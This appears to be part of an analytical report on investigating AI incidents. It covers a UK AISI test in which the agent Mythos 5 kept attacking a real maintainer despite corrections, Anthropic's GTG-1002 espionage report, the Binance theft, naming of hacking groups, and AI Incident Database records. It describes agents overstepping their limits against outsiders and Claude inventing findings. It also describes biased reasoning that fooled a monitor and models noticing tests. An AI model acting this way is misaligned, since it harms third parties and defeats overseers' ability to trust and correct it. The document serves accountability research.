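AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nothing monitored the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within its scope. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

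The programmer Willison (2026) called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open access and disabled filters. This is a fair criticism of the set-up, but it is less convincing as an explanation. Although the attacks required open access, 112 of the 122 runs had the same access and involved no unsanctioned action.

Turning off the filters is a weak basis for blame, because leaving them on would have prevented the test as well as the attacks. Anthropic tested its own filters on the transcripts of its three main incidents and found that they would have stopped each session almost immediately, triggered by the instructions for the exercise. It would be fairer to expect the agents to have been limited to approved sites or monitored live, and the institute now plans to do both.

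The effect of the faulty prompts is harder to assess. Near-impossible tasks may well push a model towards forbidden solutions, but UK AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Publishing each model's rate of misconduct with and without the faulty prompts would show how much the prompts contributed.

### The two October analyses

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident. Anthropic's tone had changed since August. It had responded then by calling for wider discussion of how to test more capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the incident shows about the model. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*,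 describes the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

Järviniemi and colleagues re-ran the attack with simulated replies, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. Long transcripts exceed what a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces them with a summary. The original summary misleadingly called the real maintainer a "persona". The researchers corrected such wording and added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. The model kept attacking in every re-run, even with all 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 re-runs.

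The misleading label was therefore not needed to keep the attack going. The re-runs can't show whether the label helped start the attack, because every summary described an attack already under way.

This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement stopped the attack on PyPI. The placement of the statements may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while the institute's corrections were in a summary of earlier work, and Anthropic had found that reminders become less effective within a few turns. Nobody has published a test of the same statement in both positions.

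The institute's researchers also paused the model to ask about its target. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked when they let it resume the task. Five of the other six models in that comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

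When Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated, its reasons were often invalid. In 90 percent of answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. Every invalid argument the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this *motivated reasoning*, which is similar to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

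XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models do better. Anthropic had proposed better training as an explanation in September. The other explanation is that the newer models recognise the test.

### Models that notice the test

A test can exaggerate the danger if the model detects that its targets are fake, because it may attack targets it would leave alone if they were real. If the model detects that the test is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger.

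Järviniemi and colleagues searched the reasoning traces for signs that the models suspected invented tool results or an alignment test. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning invented results, so its score of 32 percent is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often, and the researchers could not tell how much of these models' improvement was real. Anthropic's training experiment is evidence that better training helps, but it also relied on simulations to measure bias.

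Re-run tests of these attacks are limited because the dispute is over how a model acts when its targets are real, and no responsible investigator will supply real targets. Any claim in a re-run that the victim is a real person is false, so a model is right to doubt it. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model calls its surroundings simulated, because models in these incidents called their surroundings simulated too while attacking real people.

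A model's biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning trace and left the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Investigators with a stake in the result

Anthropic was investigating its own model and tests. Its admission about the training exercises damages the company, so it deserves more weight than the claim that the newer models it now sells behave better. AISI was judging its own set-up, though its findings about Mythos 5 concern another organisation's product.

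The two October analyses are also not fully independent, because the teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked and both relied heavily on Claude models for grading. The institute also used Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results, including those of OpenAI's models. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

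METR could provide a more independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, covers other transcripts as well as those of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR transcripts and access for a separate review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

The terms of access affect how much such a review can prove. For another METR report that October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk assessment using only Anthropic's document, and the company could veto publication or remove passages. They state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

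### Graded findings

For Anthropic's incidents, the findings below concern the PyPI attack by Mythos 5:

| | Anthropic as developer | The partner as test builder | Anthropic as tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Trained a model that carried on despite signs of real victims | Left internet access open in an environment meant to be sealed | Ran the model for hours without live monitoring |
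| Causal role | But-for cause | But-for cause | But-for cause |
| Probability | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Confidence | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rival explanations | A better-trained model would also have attacked after reading that it was offline; partly tested | The model would have broken out of a sealed environment; untested for this one | A monitor built before the incident would have missed it; later ones catch it |
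| Evidence custody | Anthropic; it has published the transcript but not the training records | The partner and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise when METR reports | 5 December 2026; to revise when METR reports | 5 December 2026; to revise when METR reports |

In a separate simulation of sealed environments, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60 percent of runs, so the partner's finding is not "almost certain".

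For the institute's incident, comparing the models under equal conditions gives a higher figure for the developer. The simulated rate was 60 percent for Mythos 5 and 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these rates carry over to the live internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol is taken as the alternative, the probability that the incident would not have happened without Mythos 5's particular tendencies is at least 88 percent.

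| | Anthropic as developer | AISI as test builder | AISI as tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Trained a model unusually ready to attack outsiders | Gave some agents a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible | Allowed open internet access without limits or live monitoring |
| Causal role | But-for cause | Contributing factor | But-for cause |
| Probability | Very likely | Roughly even chance | Almost certain |
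| Confidence | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Rival explanations | Conditions in the July runs differed between models; the later comparison counts against this | The task's difficulty alone had the same effect; no published comparison | The agents would have broken out of a closed environment; none tried to in these runs |
| Evidence custody | AISI holds the transcripts and Anthropic the training records | AISI | AISI; GitHub holds its own record of the accounts |
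| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise when METR reports | 5 December 2026; to revise if AISI publishes results by prompt | 5 December 2026; to revise when METR reports |

No finding reaches high confidence, although the records are fuller than in any earlier AI case except the Tempe crash. The Tempe investigators had not built or tested the car, and they could check Uber's data against Volvo's. METR would need similar independence, including the freedom to choose its own transcripts, repeat the decisive re-runs and publish the results without either organisation's consent.

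## Attackers who use or hijack AI: Anthropic's 2025 espionage report and the Binance theft

In the next two cases, people set out to do harm and an AI system helped them, whereas nobody had told the agents in the 2026 tests to attack outsiders. According to Anthropic, Chinese state hackers used its model Claude to spy on companies and governments in 2025. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance says the hackers took over one of its own AI tools in the process.

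Investigators of either case have to identify the attacker and explain what the AI system contributed, and evidence for one rarely helps with the other. A complete record of Claude's activity might not show who was instructing it, and a North Korean officer might confess without mentioning the AI tool.

### What Anthropic disclosed about GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) as a full report and a shorter web summary. Anthropic labelled the attacker GTG-1002.

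The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign. The operators had told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

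In the web summary, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report states this as fact. Anthropic did not explain the basis for this attribution in either document, although it described Claude's role at length.

Anthropic inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It first reported a peak of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still faster than a person could type, but speed alone shows only that software was sending the requests, not how many decisions the operators had left to Claude. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers the doubts about the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures Claude's share of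 the work, not its share of the causation. The operators did the remaining 10 to 20 percent, and the campaign would not have happened without their decisions.

### What outsiders could not check

Reports on intrusions usually include *indicators of compromise*, traces that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

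A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator "or attribution hint". Indicators could confirm that the break-ins happened and might connect them to a known group's servers. They would reveal much less about Claude, because a victim's logs record the commands that arrived but not whether a person or a model wrote them. An outsider would need the transcripts to check Claude's part.

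According to SC Media, the security community normally looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies after a claim of this kind. Anthropic's report contained none of them. Secrecy can be justified, because publishing an indicator also shows attackers what to change. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

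Anthropic's analysts may well be entitled to high confidence on the evidence they hold, but their readers can't borrow it.

### The model developer as attributor

A model developer can see parts of an attack that no victim can. Anthropic could compare one group's requests across all 30 targets, while each target could observe only its own network. Anthropic could also warn organisations that had noticed nothing.

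Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude, not what they did with other tools. Its records also contained false statements, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so Anthropic could not simply count the successes that Claude reported.

The attackers wrote the prompts, so they could have planted false clues in them, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did with a forged header. An investigator would want to know whether Anthropic's attribution relied on the language and timing of the prompts, which an attacker can fake, or on evidence that is harder to forge.

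By reporting the campaign, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed. That admission is more believable because it went against the company's commercial interests. But the report also advertised Claude's capabilities and recommended AI for cyber defence, a use for which Anthropic sells Claude. One researcher quoted by BleepingComputer called the report "marketing guff". A state-sponsored attacker also makes a more impressive story than a criminal gang, so there is the same reason to be suspicious of the attribution.

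Such attributions have since become routine. Malpedia, a malware catalogue hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists 37 GTG labels for a report Anthropic published in September 2026.

### When deliberate misuse relieves a developer

In law, an *intervening cause* is a later act that comes between one party's conduct and the harm. A stranger's deliberate crime often relieves the earlier party of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master key on the reception desk can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. The burglar's crime can change who is liable for the loss, but the hotel's carelessness is still one of the causes of the loss, because the burglar used the key.

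Anthropic could foresee this kind of misuse because it had identified hackers using Claude in June 2025, three months before it detected GTG-1002. The remaining questions are whether it took reasonable care and whether more care would have helped.

The attackers' lie counts in the developer's favour if a careful professional would also have believed it. A human security tester would probably have asked for proof of permission before probing government agencies in several countries. But the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude did not see the wider purpose. Anthropic was better placed to notice the pattern because it could monitor whole accounts. It says the deception worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It has not published how long detection took, which is the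 figure outsiders most need to judge its monitoring.

Stronger safeguards might only have sent the attackers to another company's model. Anthropic thinks the case "likely reflects" how the most advanced models behave, although it had evidence only about its own. If that is right, Claude contributed to the break-ins but may not have been necessary for them. Anthropic could replay the saved requests to see whether its newer filters block them, but that would not show what the attackers would have done after a refusal.

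The findings below reflect the public evidence:

| | The attacker | Claude and its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | A Chinese state-sponsored group chose the targets and directed the break-ins | Claude did much of the work, and Anthropic's monitoring did not stop it in time |
| Causal role | But-for cause | Contributing factor; but-for role undetermined |
| Probability | Likely | Very likely |
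| Confidence | Low | Low |
| Rival explanations | Another state or a criminal group left misleading clues; untested in public | Other tools or the operators did most of the work; untested in public |
| Evidence custody | Anthropic, its sharing partners and the authorities | Anthropic holds the transcripts |
| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise if a government or victim publishes evidence | 5 December 2026; to revise if outsiders can examine the transcripts |

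The claim about Claude's role is more probable because Anthropic observed that role directly and admitted it against its own interest. Confidence is still low because nobody outside the company has published a check of the records.

### Naming the Binance thieves

The thieves emptied Binance's wallets on 29 October 2026. Two days later, the FBI stated that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It linked the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation, but gave no confidence level. The tracing company TRM Labs had named the same group a day earlier with "high confidence" (Stone, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*).

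Investigators could move so quickly partly because cryptocurrency payments are recorded publicly. The FBI published a list of addresses that had received the stolen money, and anyone can follow payments between them. No company can withhold these records, but they don't show who controls an address.

Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers, so observers who think they are tracking North Korea are actually tracking the launderers. The link to North Korea therefore has to come from other evidence. Several experts saw a resemblance to earlier North Korean thefts, but imitators can copy methods that have been made public. The FBI may have better evidence that it has not released.

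On the evening of the FBI's announcement, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack in history* (Condon, 2026). He gave no reason, so the remark is weak evidence against the attribution. North Korea's denial is weaker still, because its government would probably have denied the theft whether or not it was guilty.

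### The hijacked AI tool

Binance gave three accounts of the theft in five days. On 30 October, its *Security Incident Update* suggested that the attacker had got in through one engineer's laptop, and did not mention AI. The next day, chief executive Richard Teng said that the attacker had destroyed tools and traces while moving through the company's systems, and Binance reported further points of entry. It first mentioned the AI tool in a longer report on 3 November.

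Greig (2026) summarises that report in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September a fake recruiter tricked another engineer into infecting a second computer.

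According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers used that computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of two wallet developers' systems on 20 October. The theft followed nine days later.

Binance called this "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean several things. The tool may have had more access than it needed, in which case Binance contributed as its deployer. The model inside it may have carried out a request that it should have refused, which could make the model's developer a contributor as well. Or the attackers may have replaced the tool with their own version, so that the original model played no part. The public accounts do not identify the tool or the model, or describe what the tool did.

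Some commentators were nevertheless quick to blame AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The strongest causal claim is in the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. The June download is a poor basis for that claim. The attackers used a popular AI product as bait, but another popular program might have worked as well, and no AI system had to act for the trick to work. The speed of the laundering doesn't show that the thieves used AI either. Tom Robinson of the tracing company Elliptic thought the laundering was ordinary automation under human supervision and probably not the work of an AI agent.

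### Was the victim's AI the only novelty?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements, including a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and says "none of it required a model". His account seems to rely on Binance's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the facts.

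Segal's argument usefully corrects Zhao's, since nothing in Binance's account shows that the attackers brought their own AI. But the AI tool wasn't necessarily important just because it was new. If the attackers could have reached the two developers' computers by familiar methods, the tool made the theft easier but wasn't necessary. The overly broad permission may have mattered more, even though security teams have dealt with such permissions for decades.

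Binance is still responsible for weaknesses it could foresee, even though the attackers acted intentionally. The company says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake job offers, so it knew that its engineers were targets. It should have assumed that an intruder on an engineer's computer would try every available tool, including AI tools. If the AI tool in this case had more access than it needed, Binance contributed to the theft.

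The developer of the model used in the Binance theft has a better defence than Anthropic had. GTG-1002 used Claude directly, through accounts that Anthropic could monitor. The Binance attackers worked from an employee's computer, so their requests may have looked like that employee's. If the tool did only what a real engineer could properly have asked of it, the fault lay in the access controls around it.

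| | The attacker | Binance's internal AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | North Korea's TraderTraitor group planned and carried out the theft | Binance ran a tool that intruders could use to reach other employees' systems |
| Causal role | But-for cause | Contributing factor; but-for role undetermined |
| Probability | Very likely | Likely |
| Confidence | Moderate | Low |
| Rival explanations | Another group imitated TraderTraitor; the FBI has not published enough to rule this out | The attackers would have reached the same computers just as easily without it; untested |
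| Evidence custody | The FBI and Binance; the payment trail is public | Binance; the attackers destroyed some traces |
| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; to revise if the FBI publishes its evidence | 5 December 2026; to revise if the outside review is published |

Binance has hired a security company to check its findings. The AI tool's log of requests and actions would be the most useful record for that review, if Binance stored a copy where the attackers could not delete it.

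## One actor, several names: hacking groups and AI systems

The FBI blames the October 2026 Binance theft on a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor, and Anthropic uses the name GTG-1002 for a group of hackers who misused Claude. Investigators invented both names, and other companies may be tracking the same people under different ones. An *alias* is one of several names for the same actor, system or event. Someone who combines two reports without knowing whether the names in them are aliases may count one group as two or blame one group for another's work. AI incidents cause similar confusion. News reports use "OpenAI", "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4o" almost interchangeably, although they are a company, a product and a model.

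### Four names for a Russian group

In April 2021 the American and British governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The hackers have at least four well-known names. The security company Mandiant called them APT29, CrowdStrike calls them Cozy Bear, and Microsoft calls them Midnight Blizzard. Mandiant also gave the SolarWinds intruders a temporary label, UNC2452, in which "UNC" is short for "uncategorized". MITRE ATT&CK's *APT29* (2017), a regularly updated entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, lists 14 associated names.

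Security companies usually name a group before they know who belongs to it. They start from a cluster of related break-ins, as in Unit 42's framework, and each company sees different break-ins. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* explains that a firewall company may not have the data CrowdStrike collects from its customers' computers. Data-protection duties also limit what companies can share, and waiting for everyone to agree would delay warnings to victims.

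Suppose one company investigates break-ins 1 to 6, another investigates 4 to 9, and each gives its set a name. Both names cover break-ins 4 to 6. The same people may or may not have carried out the other six, and neither company has the data to check the other's conclusion.

Companies also differ in when they will link two clusters. CrowdStrike does not accept another organisation's attribution without verifying it. When its chief executive testified to a Senate committee about SolarWinds in February 2021, he called the intruders StellarParticle and did not name Russia. Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29 only in 2022, according to an update to *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021). In December 2021 its researchers had thought it "plausible" that two newer clusters were also the same group but lacked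 the evidence for high confidence, O'Donnell-Welch reported. By the following April, Mandiant had merged one of the two into APT29, so a list of aliases can go out of date within months.

Even after such mergers, two companies' names may not cover the same activity. Mandiant wrote in 2022 that Nobelium, a Microsoft name later replaced with Midnight Blizzard, referred to "some" APT29 activity. MITRE ATT&CK also lists UNC3524 under APT29, although Malpedia's *UNC3524* describes techniques that partly overlap with those of both APT29 and APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. ATT&CK does not present its listed names as exact matches, and it has changed their heading from "Aliases" to "Associated Groups".

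### The Microsoft and CrowdStrike mapping

On 2 June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a shared list that matches their names for the hacking groups they both track. Their analysts had compared more than 80 groups directly, whereas earlier lists mostly came from outsiders who had to rely on public reports. CrowdStrike (2025) gave two examples. Microsoft's Secret Blizzard and CrowdStrike's Venomous Bear are the same Russian group. CrowdStrike wrote only that Volt Typhoon and Vanguard Panda are both Chinese state-sponsored, which is a weaker claim because one government can run several groups.

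Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* rules out a single naming standard. A spokesperson told The Register that imposing one would be "technologically challenging and may affect intelligence", according to Lyons. More basically, the companies can't share a name until they agree on which break-ins it covers, and they can't do that without pooling private data.

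Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* welcomes the list but objects that there is still no public naming system independent of any vendor. It notes that NATO has standard names for aircraft and missiles and doctors have standard codes for diseases, and argues that companies keep their own names partly for marketing. The complaint about marketing is fair. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon have similar names, but the first spied on telephone companies and the second prepared to disrupt infrastructure.

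The comparison with aircraft is weaker because several countries can photograph the same aircraft. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) compares hacking groups with stars, which any observatory can find from their coordinates. A break-in, however, happens once, on a private network, and a company that had no data from that network at the time cannot verify another company's account of it.

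The list is also limited in scope. Roa and colleagues sorted 3,287 published names into 977 clusters of apparent aliases, about 370 of which contain more than one name. The list's first version covered only a fraction of these. Forrester says in *Decoding The Naming Game* that security teams rarely act on a group's name, because the group's methods and its effect on their own systems matter more. It wants an open alias database run by a neutral body.

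No neutral body has taken over the list. Microsoft still maintains its own table of names, and the current version is dated 6 March (Microsoft, 2026). Google had promised to contribute to the shared list, but in July 2026 it introduced new names, and APT29 became Ice Relic. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* calls this "yet another naming system". The new names do make Google's own records more consistent, because Mandiant and another Google team had used different names for the same groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) says the old names remain searchable and acknowledges that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible.

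### How one bad link joins two groups

Roa and colleagues built their clusters by combining eight public lists of aliases and treating every link as correct. They then examined the largest clusters and found several mistakes.

One case concerned Grizzly Steppe, the American government's name for Russian hacking that included the intrusion into a political party in 2015 and 2016. Two groups took part, APT29 and APT28, which belong to separate Russian intelligence services. One list gave Grizzly Steppe as an alias of APT29, and the name was already linked to APT28, so the method treated the two as one group.

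Another mistake arose because two unrelated campaigns were both called Operation Daybreak. The encyclopedia used as a source for one of the lists stated that they were different, but the list didn't reflect this.

A wrong link does more damage in a larger cluster, because every name in a cluster counts as an alias of every other. A cluster of *n* names has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the largest, with 514 names, has 131,841. A single link, between Dark Seoul and Bronze Edison, joins 114 of those names, including North Korea's Lazarus Group, to the other 400, which include many Chinese groups. Removing it eliminates 114 × 400 = 45,600 pairs, or almost 35 percent. Public evidence can't settle whether that link is wrong.

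An investigator can avoid most of this by chaining names together only when they refer to exactly the same actor. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but this doesn't hold for overlaps. Grizzly Steppe's overlap with both APT28 and APT29 doesn't show that the two are the same group, or even that they worked together.

### Company, product, model and version

People often know which company was involved in an AI incident but not which part of its system a name refers to. A useful record separately identifies the company, its product, the model inside the product and the model version running at the time. It also includes the *configuration*, meaning the instructions, settings and access rights then in force.

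The version matters because developers change models without renaming them. GPT-4o kept its name through the April 2025 update that made it excessively flattering. An investigator who re-ran a conversation with that version on a later GPT-4o could get a harmless answer and wrongly clear the model. Configuration can matter just as much. The Volvo that Thatcham tested and the one that killed Elaine Herzberg were both XC90s, but only the first had Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

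Some products' names give no indication of the model inside. A *wrapper* is a product that one company builds on another's model and sells under its own name. Suppose one clinic uses an appointment assistant called DeskMate, another uses one called FrontDoor, and each assistant cancels a whole day's bookings. If both run on the same model, the two incidents are evidence about that model, but nobody will compare them unless the records include the model's name. A wrapper's maker can also replace the model without renaming the product, so two failures of DeskMate might involve different models.

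It can be unclear who developed an open model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and train it further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by training Meta's Llama model further on text from its own R1 model. Both companies are therefore developers of the released model, and a record that lists only "Llama" or only "DeepSeek" omits one of them. If the model caused harm, an investigator could run the original Llama under the same conditions to see whether the fault was there before DeepSeek's training.

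Facebook became Meta in 2021, and since only the name changed, the two names are true aliases. Uber's self-driving group and Aurora are not aliases, although Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell the group to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and much of the staff and technology moved. Aurora did not run the test in Tempe, so a database that treated the two names as equal would wrongly attribute the fatal crash there to Aurora.

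A single event can also have several identifiers, such as a court's case number, a regulator's file number and an entry number in each public database. Some records overlap without being duplicates. For example, the GTG-1002 campaign could have one record for the whole operation and another for the break-in at a single victim, and adding the two together would count that victim twice.

### Merge rules in the AI Incident Database

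The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to keep one main name for each company, person or system, and to treat abbreviations, spelling variants and translations as aliases. A former name also counts as an alias if sources establish that it refers to the same thing. Editors must not merge a company with its product or a parent company with its subsidiary. The database lists products and models in a separate field from the companies that made or used them.

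Editors may not guess at a missing name either. If a lawyer files a document full of AI-generated errors and does not say which tool was used, editors may not infer the developer from the law firm's clients, the style of the text or a chatbot's popularity. They can enter a general class, such as "generative AI developers", if the evidence supports it.

The database's software suggests possible duplicates by scoring how similar their names are. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that "similarity is not identity", because a parent company and its subsidiary, or two agencies with similar names, may also score high. Before merging two entries, an editor has to open both and compare their incidents and roles.

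When an editor confirms a merge, the software moves every reference to the surviving entry and redirects the old one. Editors cannot undo this through the ordinary interface. If they discover they have merged two different companies, they have to stop, and someone may need to restore the entries from the underlying database. Creating new entries instead can make the mistake worse, because nobody may remember which incident belonged to which company.

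A *mapping* keeps both entries and records a link between them. If the link turns out to be wrong, an editor can delete it, and every incident is still under its original name. A false merge destroys the information needed to reverse it, so a mapping is safer when the evidence is less certain. A missing link can hide a pattern, but an editor can add the link later. Merging is still sensible for a misspelling or a missing "Inc.", where no useful information is lost.

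Mappings do require more work from readers, who have to follow the links themselves, and a missing link can cause them to miss relevant information. Roa and colleagues describe four names for a hacking group that were together associated with six malware families, while the full cluster of 81 aliases was associated with 321. An analyst who looked up only those four names would have missed most of the recorded malware, although some of the 321 families may belong to other groups that were linked by mistake.

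### An example record

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is a good test because the product's name hides most of what an investigator needs. The record below uses only public information:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Replit | Its chief executive acknowledged the deletion |
| Product | Replit's coding agent | Jason Lemkin published his conversation with it |
| Model | Unknown | Lemkin's company did not name one |
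| Version | Unknown | Replit's log of the session might show it |
| Configuration | One database for previews, testing and the live app; a freeze that existed only as an instruction in the conversation | Accounts by Lemkin's company, and Replit's later changes |

A second table holds the links. *Same* means that two names refer to exactly the same thing, *overlapping* that they share some but not all of their content, and *uncertain* that the evidence does not settle the matter:

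| First name | Second name | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replit" as developer in the AI Incident Database | Replit, the company | Same | Both refer to the company |
| Replit's agent in July 2025 | Replit's agent in December 2026 | Overlapping | The product has continued, but Replit now separates test data from live data |
| The model in Lemkin's session | Any model that Replit is known to have used | Uncertain | No public record identifies the model in that session |
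| The deletion of the database | Lemkin's whole trial of Replit | Overlapping | The trial also included fake data and a second broken freeze |

Each link should also record who made it and when, since the evidence may change. If Replit released its log, an investigator could fill in the model and version and change "uncertain" to "same" without editing the other entries.

The AI Incident Database lists only Replit for this incident, so a search for another company's models would miss it even if that company had trained the model involved. A later investigator who sees the blank model field would at least know to ask Replit which model was involved.

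## The AI Incident Database

The entry that names only Replit is in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of AI failures. Its founders wanted to copy aviation, where shared accident records have helped airlines avoid repeating one another's mistakes. But specialist investigators produce aviation's records, while this database relies mostly on news reports. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In late September the newest entry on the database's front page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) was number 1697.

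Readers who look up a company in the AI Incident Database find a list of incidents beside its name. How much they can learn from the list about the company's role depends on how editors make the records.

### From reports to records

A *report* in the database is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's statement. Editors copy its text without rewriting it. An *incident record* is the editors' own summary of one event, with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Several reports can support one record. Atherton and McGregor, whose October 2026 editorial guide sets the rules, give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, editors add its notice to the existing record because the event is the same.

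Each record has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. The word "alleged" is part of the field names and stays even after a company admits its role or a court rules on it, so it doesn't indicate how strong a particular claim is.

The deployer field is the hardest to interpret, because it can name a user as well as a company. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), the record of Adam Raine's death, lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer. *Incident 1204*, the record of the Soelberg murder-suicide, lists Soelberg himself as the deployer. Both had used ChatGPT as members of the public. A count of incidents with OpenAI as deployer will therefore include Raine's death and miss the Soelberg case, although OpenAI ran the service in both. The Soelberg record also gives his name as "Erik Stein Soelberg"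 where he is the deployer and "Stein-Erik Soelberg" where he is a harmed party, so a search for one name may miss one of his two roles.

### What counts as an incident

Before creating a record, an editor has to establish that a specific event occurred, that it involved an identifiable AI system, that the system helped cause it, and that somebody suffered harm or nearly did. At least one source must support these points. The editor does not need to know the exact model.

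Atherton and McGregor offer a but-for test of causation, asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If a company's AI project leaks staff data because of an ordinary mistake in access controls, the event is excluded, since AI was only the purpose of the project. An invented citation is usually excluded too if a lawyer catches it in a draft, but it is an incident if it appears in a court filing. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.

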